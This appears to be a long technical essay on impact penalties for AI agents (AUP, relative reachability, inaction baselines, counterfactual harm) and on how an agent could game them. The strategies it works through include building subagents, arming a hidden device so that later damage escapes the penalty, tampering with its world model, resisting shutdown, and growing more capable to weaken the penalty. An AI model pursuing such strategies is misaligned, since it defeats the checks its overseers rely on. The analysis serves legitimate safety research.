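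The penalty still partly constrains the subagent. If the only direct route crosses the red button, the maker's value rises toward 1 as the subagent approaches, because the maker can earn the reward just by waiting. A heavy penalty then forces the subagent to take a longer route. Armstrong describes this as a change from "don't have the power to do this" to "don't do this". In his teleporter world, the subagent still can't press the red button, but it can gain the power to teleport, which the penalty was meant to prevent.

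A penalty on lost ability is harder to game. Armstrong moves the red button so that the agent is 15 moves away from it, and gives the subagent no legs. To make the subagent walk, the agent must hand over its own legs. The agent can then no longer reach the red button, so its value falls from γ¹⁵ to 0. An independent subagent can't restore this value, which stays at 0 if the subagent avoids the button and is also 0 after the subagent presses it, because pressing it uses up the only reward. The agent can avoid the penalty with an obedient subagent that it could send to the red button, but then the two of them together keep the ability that the penalty protects.

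AUP penalizes gains and losses alike, so the agent needs a subagent that obeys it to some extent but can't raise the agent's value above the baseline. In the grid world, a subagent with the only pair of legs would have to stay within reach of the red button and, if ordered there, take exactly eight turns to arrive. Armstrong compares this with keeping little cash in his pocket while carrying a bank card. He could always withdraw more, so his ability to hold cash never falls.

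His results answer the question of whether a subagent neutralizes each kind of penalty:

| Penalty | Stepwise inaction baseline | Fixed inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Non-indexical (twenty billion questions) | Yes | No |
| Indexical, on lost ability (relative reachability) | Yes | No |
| Indexical, on gained ability (half of AUP) | Yes | Mostly |

The answers for the stepwise baseline assume no rollouts. With rollouts, the fixed-baseline answers apply from the moment the agent builds the subagent. Armstrong thinks the results undermine AUP more than relative reachability. AUP is supposed to keep an agent from gaining power, but a subagent gets around this restriction. Relative reachability is supposed to ensure that the agent can still reach many states, and that restriction still holds.

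For AUP, Armstrong says only that an agent could "probably" build the subagent it needs. His grid worlds are small, and he designed them to show the problem. A large set of auxiliary goals would impose many conditions at once, and the subagent would have to make up for the resources used to build it. But a capable agent would have far more designs to choose from than Armstrong did. It also wouldn't need a penalty of zero, because almost any useful action will incur some penalty and the subagent only has to incur a smaller one.

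### Giving up one's own options

A ban on building subagents would have to define "subagent", and Armstrong argues in *The subagent problem is really hard* that an agent could program its subagents to avoid whatever behaviour the definition mentioned. Giving the agent a modest goal, such as doing one job and switching itself off, doesn't help either, because the agent has no reason to give its subagents the same goal. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a version of AUP meant to cover self-replication as well.

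The designers might instead add the subagent's attainable value to the penalty. Armstrong replies that the "subagent" could be a boulder. If the agent sets a boulder rolling past the red button toward the blue one, it makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south. But a robot with a fixed program can't turn south either, because its program determines its path just as momentum determines the boulder's.

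Penalizing everything that other agents do would cause another problem, because the formula doesn't distinguish subagents from people. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested deleting the term Q(s,∅) so that a subagent could no longer affect the baseline, but then noted that this would give the agent an incentive to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals. The stepwise baseline leaves both people and subagents free to respond to the agent.

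Armstrong argues that the flaw doesn't depend on subagents. The penalty measures what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. Suppose the agent in the grid world, under the penalty on gains, locks its legs so that it can only walk straight ahead. It can no longer turn toward the red button, so its attainable value doesn't rise as it passes the button, and it can take the direct corridor itself without a penalty.

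AUP's absolute difference would penalize a permanent lock, since the value would fall from 0.43 to 0. A lock with a timer would avoid this penalty. If the agent is four moves from the red button, a lock that takes four turns to open leaves it eight turns away, so the value is exactly γ⁸. The timer would have to change with the agent's position, so at two moves from the button the lock would take six turns to open. A subagent is a convenient way to make these adjustments. In Armstrong's extreme case, the subagent puts its maker in a box and promises to obey any order the maker gives, but the maker never gives one.

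The same incentive explains why an agent might give up reward to limit its own later choices, the time-inconsistency that Armstrong described in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*. The cause could plausibly have been either that the stepwise baseline resets every turn or that the penalty contains a search for the best thing the agent could do next. Armstrong (2020) concludes in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* that the search is responsible. Switching to a baseline that never resets would therefore leave the incentive in place for any penalty based on attainable value.

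## Baselines the agent cannot rewrite

A baseline that never resets would defeat the dead-man's switch, though the agent could still gain by restricting its own future actions. Every inaction baseline follows the agent's real history up to some moment and then replaces the agent's actions with pauses. The stepwise baseline branches off after the robot has propped the weight against the shelf, so it includes the weight. To exclude it, the designers must either branch before the robot arms the device or use a baseline without pauses.

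### A world in which the agent never started

The earliest branch point is before the agent does anything. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the actual world with one in which nobody succeeded in switching the AI on. Calculating what is likely in that world requires it to have a probability above zero, so they suggest sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They write X for the signal arriving and ¬X for its being lost.

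The penalty then depends on how much the future given X differs from the future given ¬X. For the twenty billion questions, the facts might include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. V stands for one complete set of values for all the facts, and the penalty is the largest difference in probability for any such set:

$$R = \max_{V}\,|P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \neg X)|$$

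Suppose one of the facts is the number of vases standing. If the signal never arrives, there is no robot to arm a device, so ten vases stand. If it arrives and the robot arms the device and barges, two stand. The probability of finding ten vases is 0 in one case and 1 in the other, so R is 1, with or without the device. (R would also be 1 for a single broken vase. Armstrong and Levinstein mention softer versions of the maximum, and telling one vase from eight would presumably require one.)

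AUP can't use this baseline as it stands. An agent that never starts can't collect any reward, so its attainable value and the divisor would both be 0.

The wire also has a practical problem. If the signal fails, the people in charge will probably try again. In the baseline world, the robot then starts a minute later and barges past the shelf anyway, so the same vases break in both worlds. The second attempt is a backup, like the second robot that takes over when the first one pauses. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge the problem and suggest adapting other methods to make the AI ignore later attempts to start it.

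Although the agent can't change what would have happened without it, it can change its own estimate of this. Naiff and Goel point out that the agent computes both the baseline and the deviation with its own world model, which gives it an incentive to tamper with the model. If the robot believed that eight vases were about to fall anyway, it could break them without a penalty. Naiff and Goel think this incentive is stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because a distorted model would also help the agent achieve goals in the real world. Any baseline that the agent has to predict has the same weakness.

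### Doing nothing from the first step

The fixed inaction baseline does not include the armed device, so the baseline value is 10 and barging incurs the full penalty of |2 − 10| / 10 = 0.8. Arming the device still incurs no penalty, but the robot gains nothing by it.

This baseline also gives the robot a reason to make the room safe again. Unhooking the weight had a penalty of 4 under the stepwise baseline. Here it has no penalty, because ten vases are standing in the baseline too. Idling and letting the weight fall has a penalty of 0.8.

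Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), gives an example in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* in which the agent creates a similar hazard unintentionally. A car accelerates toward its destination, and if it then does nothing, it will run a red light and hit a pedestrian. With the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the car incurs the penalty for hitting the pedestrian when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. By the time it reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the car has no incentive to stop and would probably be penalized if it did. The fixed baseline compares both stopping and hitting the pedestrian with never having set off, so stopping is better.

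One drawback of this baseline is offsetting. Vika argues that the task reward can deal with the harmful cases. If the agent earns a reward in every state where the vase is intact, rather than only when it takes the vase off the belt, it loses reward by putting the vase back. Some offsetting is useful, such as closing the front door after leaving for the shops.

Repeating the penalty also changes the effect of λ. If the episode continues after the robot has barged, the penalty of 0.8 recurs at every step. With γ at 0.9, this adds up to 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8, while the delivery earns a single reward of 1. The designers would have to lower λ from 1 to 0.1 to bring the total penalty back to 0.8.

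The baseline also becomes less like the present over time. After a year of deliveries, the penalty compares the actual world with one in which no boxes arrived that year. If a shop has hired staff because deliveries were reliable, those jobs count as part of the robot's impact. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing changes made long ago can cause severe harm, because people may have made decisions based on them.

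Finally, the penalty for the same action in the same room can change depending on how much time has passed. Vika suggests computing one penalty at the start, by comparing simulations of the agent's whole course of action and of idling. A plan to arm the device and then barge would leave a value of 2, compared with 10 from idling, so splitting it into two steps wouldn't lower the penalty. But the agent would need a model that predicts the effects of all its actions, whereas an inaction rollout requires only predictions about the no-op.

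### When the starting point moves

A fixed baseline protects against the device only while its starting point stays the same. For cases where designers can't write a task reward that discourages offsetting, Vika suggests restarting the baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a task reward. After taking the vase off the belt, the agent would be compared with an agent that idles from then on, so it would no longer have a reason to put the vase back.

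But the restart also brings the robot's device into the baseline. Suppose the robot has two boxes to deliver. It arms the device, carries the first box by the harmless detour without pausing, and collects its reward. Ten vases stand throughout, so it incurs no penalty. The baseline now restarts from a room with an armed device, where the first no-op topples eight vases and leaves two standing. When the robot barges through with the second box, the penalty is |2 − 2| / 2 = 0.

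Vika says designers would still need inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. A rollout run when the robot delivers the first box would reveal the falling weight, unless the device's timer runs longer than the simulation. The proposal also assumes that rewards are rare. If the robot received a small reward for every step of progress, the baseline would restart at every step and become the stepwise baseline again.

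Starting a new episode has the same effect. A simulated room usually returns to its original state between episodes, but a real one doesn't. Suppose the designers measure each day's impact against idling since that morning. On Monday evening the robot arms a device that stays inactive until someone next switches the robot on. On Tuesday the device is part of the baseline, so barging incurs no penalty. Only a robot that plans beyond Monday's reward has a reason to do this. But even if the robot doesn't plan ahead, Tuesday's baseline includes every hazard it left behind by accident.

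Restarting can also undermine Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline. If X refers to the latest start signal, a device from an earlier run exists in the ¬X world too.

Naiff and Goel discuss a compromise in which the agent commits to a plan for a set number of steps and compares it with idling over the same period. They think some offsetting within a short period may be desirable. But if each period lasts 20 steps, the robot could arm the device on the last step of one period and barge on the first step of the next.

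### Comparing with the room as it was

Another option is to compare the room after each action with the room just before it. In the rigged room, ten vases are standing before the robot barges through and two afterwards, so the penalty is again 0.8. The device has no effect on this comparison because the weight hasn't fallen.

The agent's earlier acts do change this baseline, but only by changing the real room, and each such change has its own penalty. Write V₀, V₁, …, V_T for the attainable values after successive steps. With a fixed scale of 10 and no discounting, the total penalty satisfies

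$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{|V_t - V_{t-1}|}{10} \;\ge\; \frac{|V_T - V_0|}{10}$$

The robot's total penalty for going from ten vases to two is at least 0.8, however it divides up the damage. Discounting would let it reduce that total by delaying the damage.

But this baseline also penalizes the robot for changes it didn't cause. If a cat knocks over a vase while the robot idles, the penalty is |9 − 10| / 10 = 0.1, so the robot has a reason to shut the cat out. Turner, commenting on Vika's post, said he liked this baseline a lot but that it creates a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. If the robot lets an operator switch it off, its attainable value falls from 10 to 0 and the penalty is 1, whereas blocking the operator keeps the value at 10 and avoids the penalty. The starting-state baseline, which the robot can't change at all, has a similar problem with outside events, and its penalties recur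 for as long as the changes last.

### Random actions and weak policies

Turner suggested in 2020 that designers needn't choose the no-op carefully, and that a randomly selected action would be fine as a baseline. If designers select one action at random and keep it, the robot can build a device that responds to that action. A stronger baseline would average over all the actions the robot could take.

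Suppose the robot has a hundred possible actions in the vase room. Barging leaves a value of 2, and each of the other actions leaves 10. The average is 9.92, so the penalty for barging is 7.92 / 9.92 = 0.80. A device that responds only to the no-op lowers the average to 9.84, and the penalty for barging stays at about 0.80.

The robot could instead build a device that topples the eight vases if it does anything except barge. All hundred actions would then leave a value of 2, so barging would incur no penalty. But even a robot that cared only about vases couldn't save the eight after arming the device, so arming it would immediately reduce the attainable value to 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 (one last step with ten vases, then two) and incur a penalty of 7.12 / 9.92 = 0.72.

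The robot can avoid this by building a device that spares the vases if it barges or unhooks the weight, and topples them if it does anything else. A robot that wanted to protect the vases could unhook the weight, so the value after arming is still 10, and the penalty is about 0.01. When the robot barges, 99 of the hundred actions leave a value of 2 and one leaves 10. The average is 2.08, and the penalty is 0.08 / 2.08 = 0.04. Arming and barging comes to 0.86 in total, compared with 0.79 for the detour. With only ten actions, the penalty for barging would be 0.29 and the detour would be slightly better, so averaging protects the vases best when the robot has few options.

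Turner meant his suggestion for a formula that penalizes gains in the agent's ability to do its assigned task. He thought a random action would cause trouble only if it systematically helped the agent gain that ability. An agent could try to build a source of such help, but doing so would also raise its ability, so the agent would have to disguise the gain.

A drawback of the random baseline is that it penalizes pausing. In the example, every harmless action has a penalty of about 0.01, because a random action sometimes breaks vases. A robot holding a tray of glasses would get a much larger penalty for keeping still, because most random movements would do damage.

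In the comments on Vika's post, Turner also proposed training a "dumber" policy (a rule that selects an action in each state) and using its next action as the stepwise baseline. This could help with driving, since even a poor driver steers through a bend. In the vase room, a weak policy might walk round the shelf. The device that responds to a no-op would then have no effect on the baseline, and barging would incur a penalty of 0.8. But if the robot can predict the weak policy, it can set the device to trigger on the first step of the detour. The weak policy's next action would then topple eight vases, and barging would again incur no penalty.

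The weak policy's mistakes also become the standard. If it usually knocks over three vases, the baseline value is 7. The robot can then break three vases without a penalty, but breaking none incurs a penalty of |10 − 7| / 7 = 0.43. A better policy would reduce this problem, but the designers would have to decide what good behaviour looks like in each setting. Vika says that impact measures generally try to avoid this, and that the baseline should describe what happens by default rather than what ought to happen.

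The following figures are for barging once the robot has armed the most suitable device described above.

| Baseline | Can earlier acts change it? | Penalty for barging | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent never started | No | Full, measured in facts about the world | Drift, offsetting, repeated attempts to start the agent |
| Fixed inaction | No | 0.8 | Drift, offsetting |
| Fixed inaction with restarts | Yes, before a restart | 0 | Leftover hazards become normal |
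| Starting state | No | 0.8 | Penalties for outside changes |
| Previous state | Only by changing the real room, at a price | 0.8 | Penalties for outside changes, including shutdown |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | 0 | Unsafe when pausing is dangerous |
| Average of 100 random actions | Yes | 0.04 | Pausing has a penalty |
| Weak policy | Yes | 0 | The policy's mistakes become normal |

### Backup causes and the theory of harm

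The armed device is a case of pre-emption, a familiar problem in the philosophy of harm. Pre-emption occurs when one cause produces a result that a backup cause would otherwise have produced. Under the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted definition of harm, an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. When there is a backup cause, she wouldn't have been better off, so the action isn't harmful under this definition.

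Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this account into a formula. They compare the action a with a default action ā, in circumstances x and with outcome y:

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here y* is an outcome that the default action might have produced, and U measures how well off the person is. The formula gives the expected loss compared with the default and ignores gains. Computing it requires a causal model, because statistics about outcomes don't show what would have happened to the same person under the default action.

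The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% recovery rate. But treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it, so its harm is 0. With treatment 2, half of the 20% who die would have recovered without treatment, so its harm is 0.1.

Richens and colleagues let the person asking the question choose the default action, which can be something other than doing nothing. A natural comparison for a drug is a placebo, and for a negligent doctor it is standard clinical practice. The default action never counts as harmful, because it would be compared with itself, but they stress that this doesn't make it morally right.

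Richens and colleagues illustrate pre-emption with a theft. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but if she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob loses the clubs either way, so the plain formula gives a harm of 0. The researchers therefore define a path-specific harm, which counts only the effects that travel along chosen causal routes. Alice's theft affects Bob directly, and also by making Eve's theft unnecessary. The researchers exclude the second route by holding Eve's behaviour at what it actually was, which was not stealing. If neither had stolen the clubs, Bob would have kept them, so Alice's theft did direct harm.

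The robot is in Alice's position and its device is in Eve's. The weight falls only if the robot doesn't barge. Under the plain formula, barging does no harm because pausing would also leave a vase value of 2. Arming the device does no harm either if the robot then barges, because the vases would have broken without the device. Each step counts as harmless, although together they leave eight broken vases. The path-specific measure compares barging with pausing while keeping the weight where it actually was, so it doesn't fall in either case. Pausing would then leave ten vases standing, so barging did a harm of 10 − 2 = 8.

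So the path-specific measure catches a backup cause that the agent installed itself, if the designers recognize the device as a backup and set the measure to hold it fixed. They also can't exclude every route that passes through the device. If a person blocks the robot's way and the robot lets the weight fall, barging does no damage and the harm comes from arming the device. The measure counts that harm only if the designers keep the route from the weight to the vases.

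Richens and colleagues argue that the causal model alone doesn't determine which routes to exclude. In one of their cases, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which happens to stop Eve from stealing $2. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who has no other way to stop the torture, shoots him first so that he dies painlessly. The two cases have the same causal structure. Richens and colleagues judge the theft by its direct harm, but they judge the shooting by its total effect because Alice shot Bob to prevent the torture.

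They also discuss a rival definition that searches through everything one could hold fixed, so nobody would have to identify the device. They object that it counts too much as harm. Suppose a soldier is drowning. One enemy will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second enemy kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first enemy didn't shoot, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so under the rival definition the officer harmed him. But the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

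The officer differs from the robot because he didn't put the gunmen there. A path-specific measure of a single step doesn't reflect this difference. Suppose the robot catches the falling weight, breaking two vases but saving six. If the owner carelessly left the weight there, the total effect seems the right measure, and the robot did some good. If the robot hung the weight itself, it deserves no credit for saving the six.

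To tell these cases apart, the comparison has to go back to the step at which someone set up the hazard. For sequential decisions, Richens and colleagues sketch a version of their formula that compares each step's reward with what the default action would have earned from the same state. If the default is a pause, this version has the same flaw as the stepwise baseline, and the total harm of arming and then barging is 0. If the designers instead treat arming and barging as one action and compare it with idling throughout, the harm is 8. This is the fixed inaction baseline again, so it also drifts as the agent's history gets longer.

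## Growing more capable to shrink the penalty

Even if an agent can't change the baseline, it can shrink the penalty if it can increase the divisor. In AUP the divisor is Q(s,∅), which rises as the agent becomes more capable. Turner pointed out in 2020 that this weakens the penalty just as the agent gains power. An action that changes the attainable value by 5 has a penalty of 5/10 = 0.5 when Q(s,∅) is 10, but only 5/100 = 0.05 when Q(s,∅) is 100, even though the action may do the same damage in both cases.

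Growing more capable shrinks the penalty for effects of a fixed size, which include most damage to particular objects. The penalty for shutdown stays the same, because shutdown removes all of the agent's attainable value, and that change is 100% of the divisor however large the divisor is.

A similar flaw can arise in ordinary robot training. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a training method that reduces a robot's penalty for wasting power when the robot violates a safety constraint.

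### What the growth costs

AUP penalizes the agent for becoming more capable. In the vase room, taking charge of seventy more vases lowered the penalty for an eight-vase accident from 0.8 to 0.1, but acquiring all seventy in one action would add a penalty of 70/10 = 7. Acquiring them one at a time would add 1/10 for the first, 1/11 for the second and so on down to 1/79 for the last, or 2.12 in total, because each new vase enlarges the divisor for the next. Either penalty is larger than the 0.7 reduction for a single accident, so the robot wouldn't acquire the vases for that alone.

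For growth from 10 to 100, one jump costs |100 − 10| / 10 = 9. If the agent grows in n steps that each multiply its attainable value by the same ratio, the total is

$$n\left(10^{1/n}-1\right)\;\longrightarrow\;\ln 10\approx 2.30\quad\text{as } n\to\infty$$

Once the agent has grown more capable, its penalty for each later action of size 5 is 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 lower. The following figures show how many of these actions it needs to break even.

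| Steps | Growth per step | Total penalty for growing | Later actions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ×10 | 9.00 | 20 |
| 2 | ×3.16 | 4.32 | 10 |
| 5 | ×1.58 | 2.92 | 7 |
| 10 | ×1.26 | 2.59 | 6 |
| 100 | ×1.02 | 2.33 | 6 |
| Limit | – | 2.30 | 6 |

An agent that plans more damage has a reason to grow more. Suppose the penalties for its planned actions would total D at its starting scale. If it first grows k-fold in very small steps, the penalty is ln k for the growth and D/k for the actions. When D is above 1, this sum is smallest at k = D, where it equals 1 + ln D. For example, a hundred actions of size 5 would have a total penalty of 50 without growth. If the agent first grows fiftyfold, the total is about 4.9, including the penalty for growing.

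These figures use a λ of 1. A different λ would scale the penalty for growing and the later reductions equally, so the number of actions needed stays the same, though λ still affects whether the task reward is worth the total penalty. The figures also leave penalties undiscounted, which favours growth because the penalty for growing comes before the reductions. If γ is 0.99 and the agent takes one damaging action per step after growing in ten steps, it needs seven actions instead of six. If γ is 0.9 and the attainable values stay the same, growing in ten steps adds a penalty of 1.69, and even an endless series of later actions would reduce the penalty by only 1.57. Growing in five larger steps would still lower the total penalty after 22 actions, because the reductions begin sooner.

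The arithmetic also works only if the agent can split its growth into steps however it likes. A robot can collect vases one by one, but it can't gain access to a building's control system in parts if that access depends on a single password.

A less obvious assumption is that Q(s,∅) doesn't already include the growth, although attainable value counts whatever reward the agent could collect by improving itself first. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 per step, and a one-step upgrade would raise this to 10. With γ at 0.9, upgrading now is worth 1 + 0.9 × 100 = 91. If the upgrade will still be available after a pause, pausing is worth 1 + 0.9 × 91 = 82.9. The penalty for upgrading is therefore 8.1/82.9, or about 0.10. But the upgrade hardly changes later penalties, because the divisor was already 82.9. An agent with many opportunities to grow may therefore have a weak penalty from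 the start. To lower its penalties much further, it would need growth not yet included in its attainable values, such as from an unexpected opportunity that it would lose by pausing.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* was more optimistic. In it, Turner conjectured that AUP steeply penalizes general self-improvement, because any useful improvement must raise the agent's abilities at some point in the period it plans for, and this rise adds to the penalty. That version scaled the penalty by the impact of a small reference action. With Q(s,∅) as the divisor, growth still adds to the penalty, but the agent can reduce the penalty for a tenfold increase from 9 to little more than 2.3.

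The task reward often gives an agent a reason to gain power already, and a lower penalty adds to that reason. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves that in a range of situations most reward functions have an optimal policy that gains power by keeping the agent's options open. The dissertation includes AUP, but Turner writes that he does not present an approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

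### Near the ceiling

The calculation so far assumed that attainable value could grow tenfold, but it often has a ceiling. In their experiments, Turner and colleagues drew auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1 and set γ to 0.996 by default. With those settings, no attainable value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. An agent that starts at 125 can therefore at most double its divisor, which would halve its later penalties.

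But the ceiling also causes a problem. Suppose the highest attainable value is 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 has a penalty of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and going from 0.9 to 0.99 has a penalty of only 0.09/0.9 = 0.1. Turner thinks the second change is more dangerous, even though its penalty is smaller. An agent might get from 0.5 to 0.9 by becoming more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions. Once it has used up these easy gains, each further gain requires more resources, and going from 0.9 to 0.99 "probably involves taking power away from people".

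He adds that even confining a superintelligent agent to a box would barely reduce its attainable value, presumably because an agent pursuing the auxiliary goal as well as possible would get out. Escaping would then barely increase that value, so the penalty for it would be small. This argument depends on how power works in the world, and the formula alone doesn't show how dangerous a step is. For a robot with a narrow auxiliary goal, the last few percent of attainable value might come from nothing more than better batteries.

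Removing the division doesn't solve this problem, since the raw changes still shrink from 0.4 to 0.09. The designers could divide by the remaining distance to the ceiling, which gives 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the first rise and 0.09/0.1 = 0.9 for the second. But they would have to know the ceiling, and near it a small error would change the penalty a lot. If they believed the ceiling was 1.1 rather than 1, the second penalty would fall to 0.09/0.2 = 0.45. Turner's response in 2020 was to divide by the value the agent loses when it does nothing for a step.

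### Simple changes to the scale

The designers could drop the divisor, replace it with a constant chosen in advance, or fix it at the value of Q(s,∅) when they activate the agent. In each case, growth no longer lowers the penalty for later actions, and splitting the growth into small steps no longer lowers the penalty for the growth itself. The figures below are for an agent whose Q(s,∅) starts at 10.

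| Scale | Growing to 100 in one jump | Growing to 100 in ten steps | Change of 5 before growth | Change of 5 after growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Q(s,∅) | 9 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| No division | 90 | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Constant of 20 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Frozen at activation | 9 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without a divisor, the penalty again depends on the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards, and the designers have to find a new λ whenever they change the goals or γ. Overman and Bayati, who leave the divisor out and adjust λ during use, object that the original AUP offers no principled way to select λ for a given safety target. Their adjustment depends on observing bad outcomes, so it suits mistakes that people can tolerate.

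A constant chosen in advance depends on units in the same way. It also has to suit every place where the agent works. In a warehouse where routine jobs change attainable values by 100, a constant of 20 gives each job a penalty of 5, and the agent would probably do nothing.

Armstrong and Levinstein use a fixed weight in their earlier formula, U = u − μR, where u is the task utility, R the impact penalty and μ the weight. They also put an upper bound on u and want the AI to be able to get close to this bound fairly easily. Otherwise the AI might accept a very large penalty for a very large gain.

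A bound of this kind would also discourage deliberate growth under AUP's moving scale. Suppose an agent's total reward can never exceed 1, and λ is 1. Tenfold growth incurs a penalty of at least 2.3, so it can never be worthwhile, however much it reduces later penalties. The protection weakens if the designers choose a smaller λ, and it doesn't apply to growth they provide themselves.

Freezing the scale at activation avoids the dependence on units, but the scale can't adapt to legitimate changes. Suppose the owners give the robot a second arm and ten times as much work, so that a routine job now changes its attainable value by 50. On a frozen scale of 10, the penalty is 5. If the robot's abilities instead decline until its attainable value is 1, it can destroy all of that value and incur a penalty of 0.1.

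It also matters when the designers measure the scale. The agents that Turner and colleagues tested without a world model had to learn their attainable values, and explored at random for 4,000 episodes before they began to favour actions with a high AUP reward. A scale frozen at the start of training would therefore have been an uninformed guess. If the designers instead remeasure the scale at every restart, the agent can grow more capable before a restart and have its penalty divided by a larger number afterwards, just as it could hide a device in a baseline that restarts.

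Even with these changes, AUP adds up the attainable values of its goals before dividing, so growth on one goal lowers the penalty for damage to another. Suppose the vase goal and a plant-watering goal are each worth 10. Barging past the shelf lowers the vase goal's value by 8, for a penalty of 8/20 = 0.4. If the robot becomes nine times better at watering, that goal is worth 90 and the penalty for the same accident falls to 8/100 = 0.08. Dividing each goal's change by its own value and taking the average would keep the penalty at (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4, and the robot would have to improve at the vase goal itself to lower it.

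### Relaxing the penalty step by step

Designers also have to decide how strong the penalty should be. Naiff and Goel point out that the agent does nothing if the weight is too high, and may cause a large unintended impact if it is too low. They add that humans may misjudge which level is safe, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that people don't.

Turner's answer is to start with a very strong penalty and relax it slowly, stopping as soon as the agent does something useful. This is safe only if the agent would start to prefer useful plans well before catastrophic ones. Turner gives conditions that guarantee this, and suggests as an example that every catastrophe should have at least ten times the impact of the most impactful reasonable plan.

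Suppose total task rewards lie between 0 and 1, reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1, and catastrophes have an impact of at least 10. The best reasonable plan earns 0.7, and the designers would accept any plan that earns at least 0.4. Once λ is below 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, the best reasonable plan beats every plan that earns less than 0.4, even one with no impact. A catastrophe earns at most 1 and is penalized by at least 10λ, so it can't beat idling until λ is below 0.1. The designers get a useful agent by the time λ falls to 0.3, and λ can fall by at least another factor of three before a catastrophe could become the best plan.

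The margin is a ratio, so it helps only if designers start with a safe λ. If they began at 0.02, the first run could end in catastrophe, because the catastrophe could be worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 while the best reasonable plan might be worth only 0.7 − 0.02 = 0.68. If they began at 1 and halved λ each time, they would stop at 0.25 at the latest. Turner accepted in 2018 that the method invites abuse by greedy people, who may keep relaxing the penalty after the agent is useful. He still preferred it to a formula with no adjustable strength, because nobody would know beforehand how much impact such a formula would allow.

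Turner and colleagues found some support for this approach in small grid worlds. In one, where an agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, side effects appeared only at small values of λ. They concluded that designers can "seemingly" lower λ until the agent becomes effective.

The guarantee assumes that each plan's impact is fixed. But when the penalty is divided by Q(s,∅), the effective weight on a change is λ/Q(s,∅), which falls as the agent becomes more capable. Suppose the designers settle on a λ of 0.25. The best reasonable plan is then worth 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45, and a catastrophe that earns 1 is worth 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. If the agent's attainable values later rise tenfold while the raw changes from the two plans stay the same, the reasonable plan is worth 0.7 − 0.025 = 0.675 and the catastrophe is worth 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The agent now prefers the catastrophe, even though λ hasn't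 changed. The catastrophe becomes better than idling once the scale has grown by a factor of more than 2.5, and better than the reasonable plan once it has grown by a factor of more than 7.5.

The agent wouldn't grow tenfold just for this one plan. At λ = 0.25, growing incurs a penalty of at least 0.58, which would leave at most 0.17 from the catastrophe, less than the 0.45 it can get without growing. But if it expects three tasks of this kind, growth is worthwhile even if it chooses the reasonable plan every time, because growth reduces the penalty on each task by 0.225. The designers could also cause the change themselves by giving the agent better equipment.

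An experiment with an ordinary training penalty shows how much an uncorrected scale factor can matter, even when the model isn't gaming anything. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies training that consistently oversamples rewarded outputs. This multiplies the reward by some factor but doesn't change a separate penalty for drifting away from a reference model, so the penalty becomes relatively weaker. When the factor was above 1, the objective the designers had chosen peaked at around step 70 and then fell, while the distorted objective kept rising. When the factor was below 1, training levelled off at a much lower reward.

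Designers could protect the margin by freezing the scale when they finish calibrating. They would then have to recalibrate, starting from a strong penalty, whenever they gave the agent new abilities, since those abilities may make new plans possible.

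## A paperclip as the unit of impact, and a test of each action's purpose

Turner's first version of AUP, in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, divided the penalty by the impact of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip. It did not divide by the agent's abilities, so an agent could not loosen the penalty by growing more capable. Turner also added intent verification, the rule against actions that don't serve the task. The reference action is meant to stop the agent from manipulating the scale, and intent verification is meant to stop it from preparing the baseline in advance.

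### Counting in paperclips

In the 2018 version, task scores and attainable values all lie between 0 and 1. The raw penalty P(s,a) is a weighted average of the changes in attainable value, so it also lies between 0 and 1. To set the scale, the designers build a machine that makes one paperclip when the agent sends it a signal. The impact unit, written I(s) here, is the raw penalty that the agent predicts for sending that signal. The agent recalculates it at every step and never has to make the paperclip. A plan's score is

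$$u'(\text{plan}) = u(\text{plan}) - \sum_t \frac{P(s_t,a_t)}{N\cdot I(s_t)}$$

Here u is the task score and N is a whole number that the designers choose, starting low. The agent can therefore cause about N paperclips' worth of impact. It will never take an action with a scaled penalty above 1, because the task score is at most 1 and pausing scores at least 0. When Turner wants to forbid an action outright, he gives it a penalty of 1.01.

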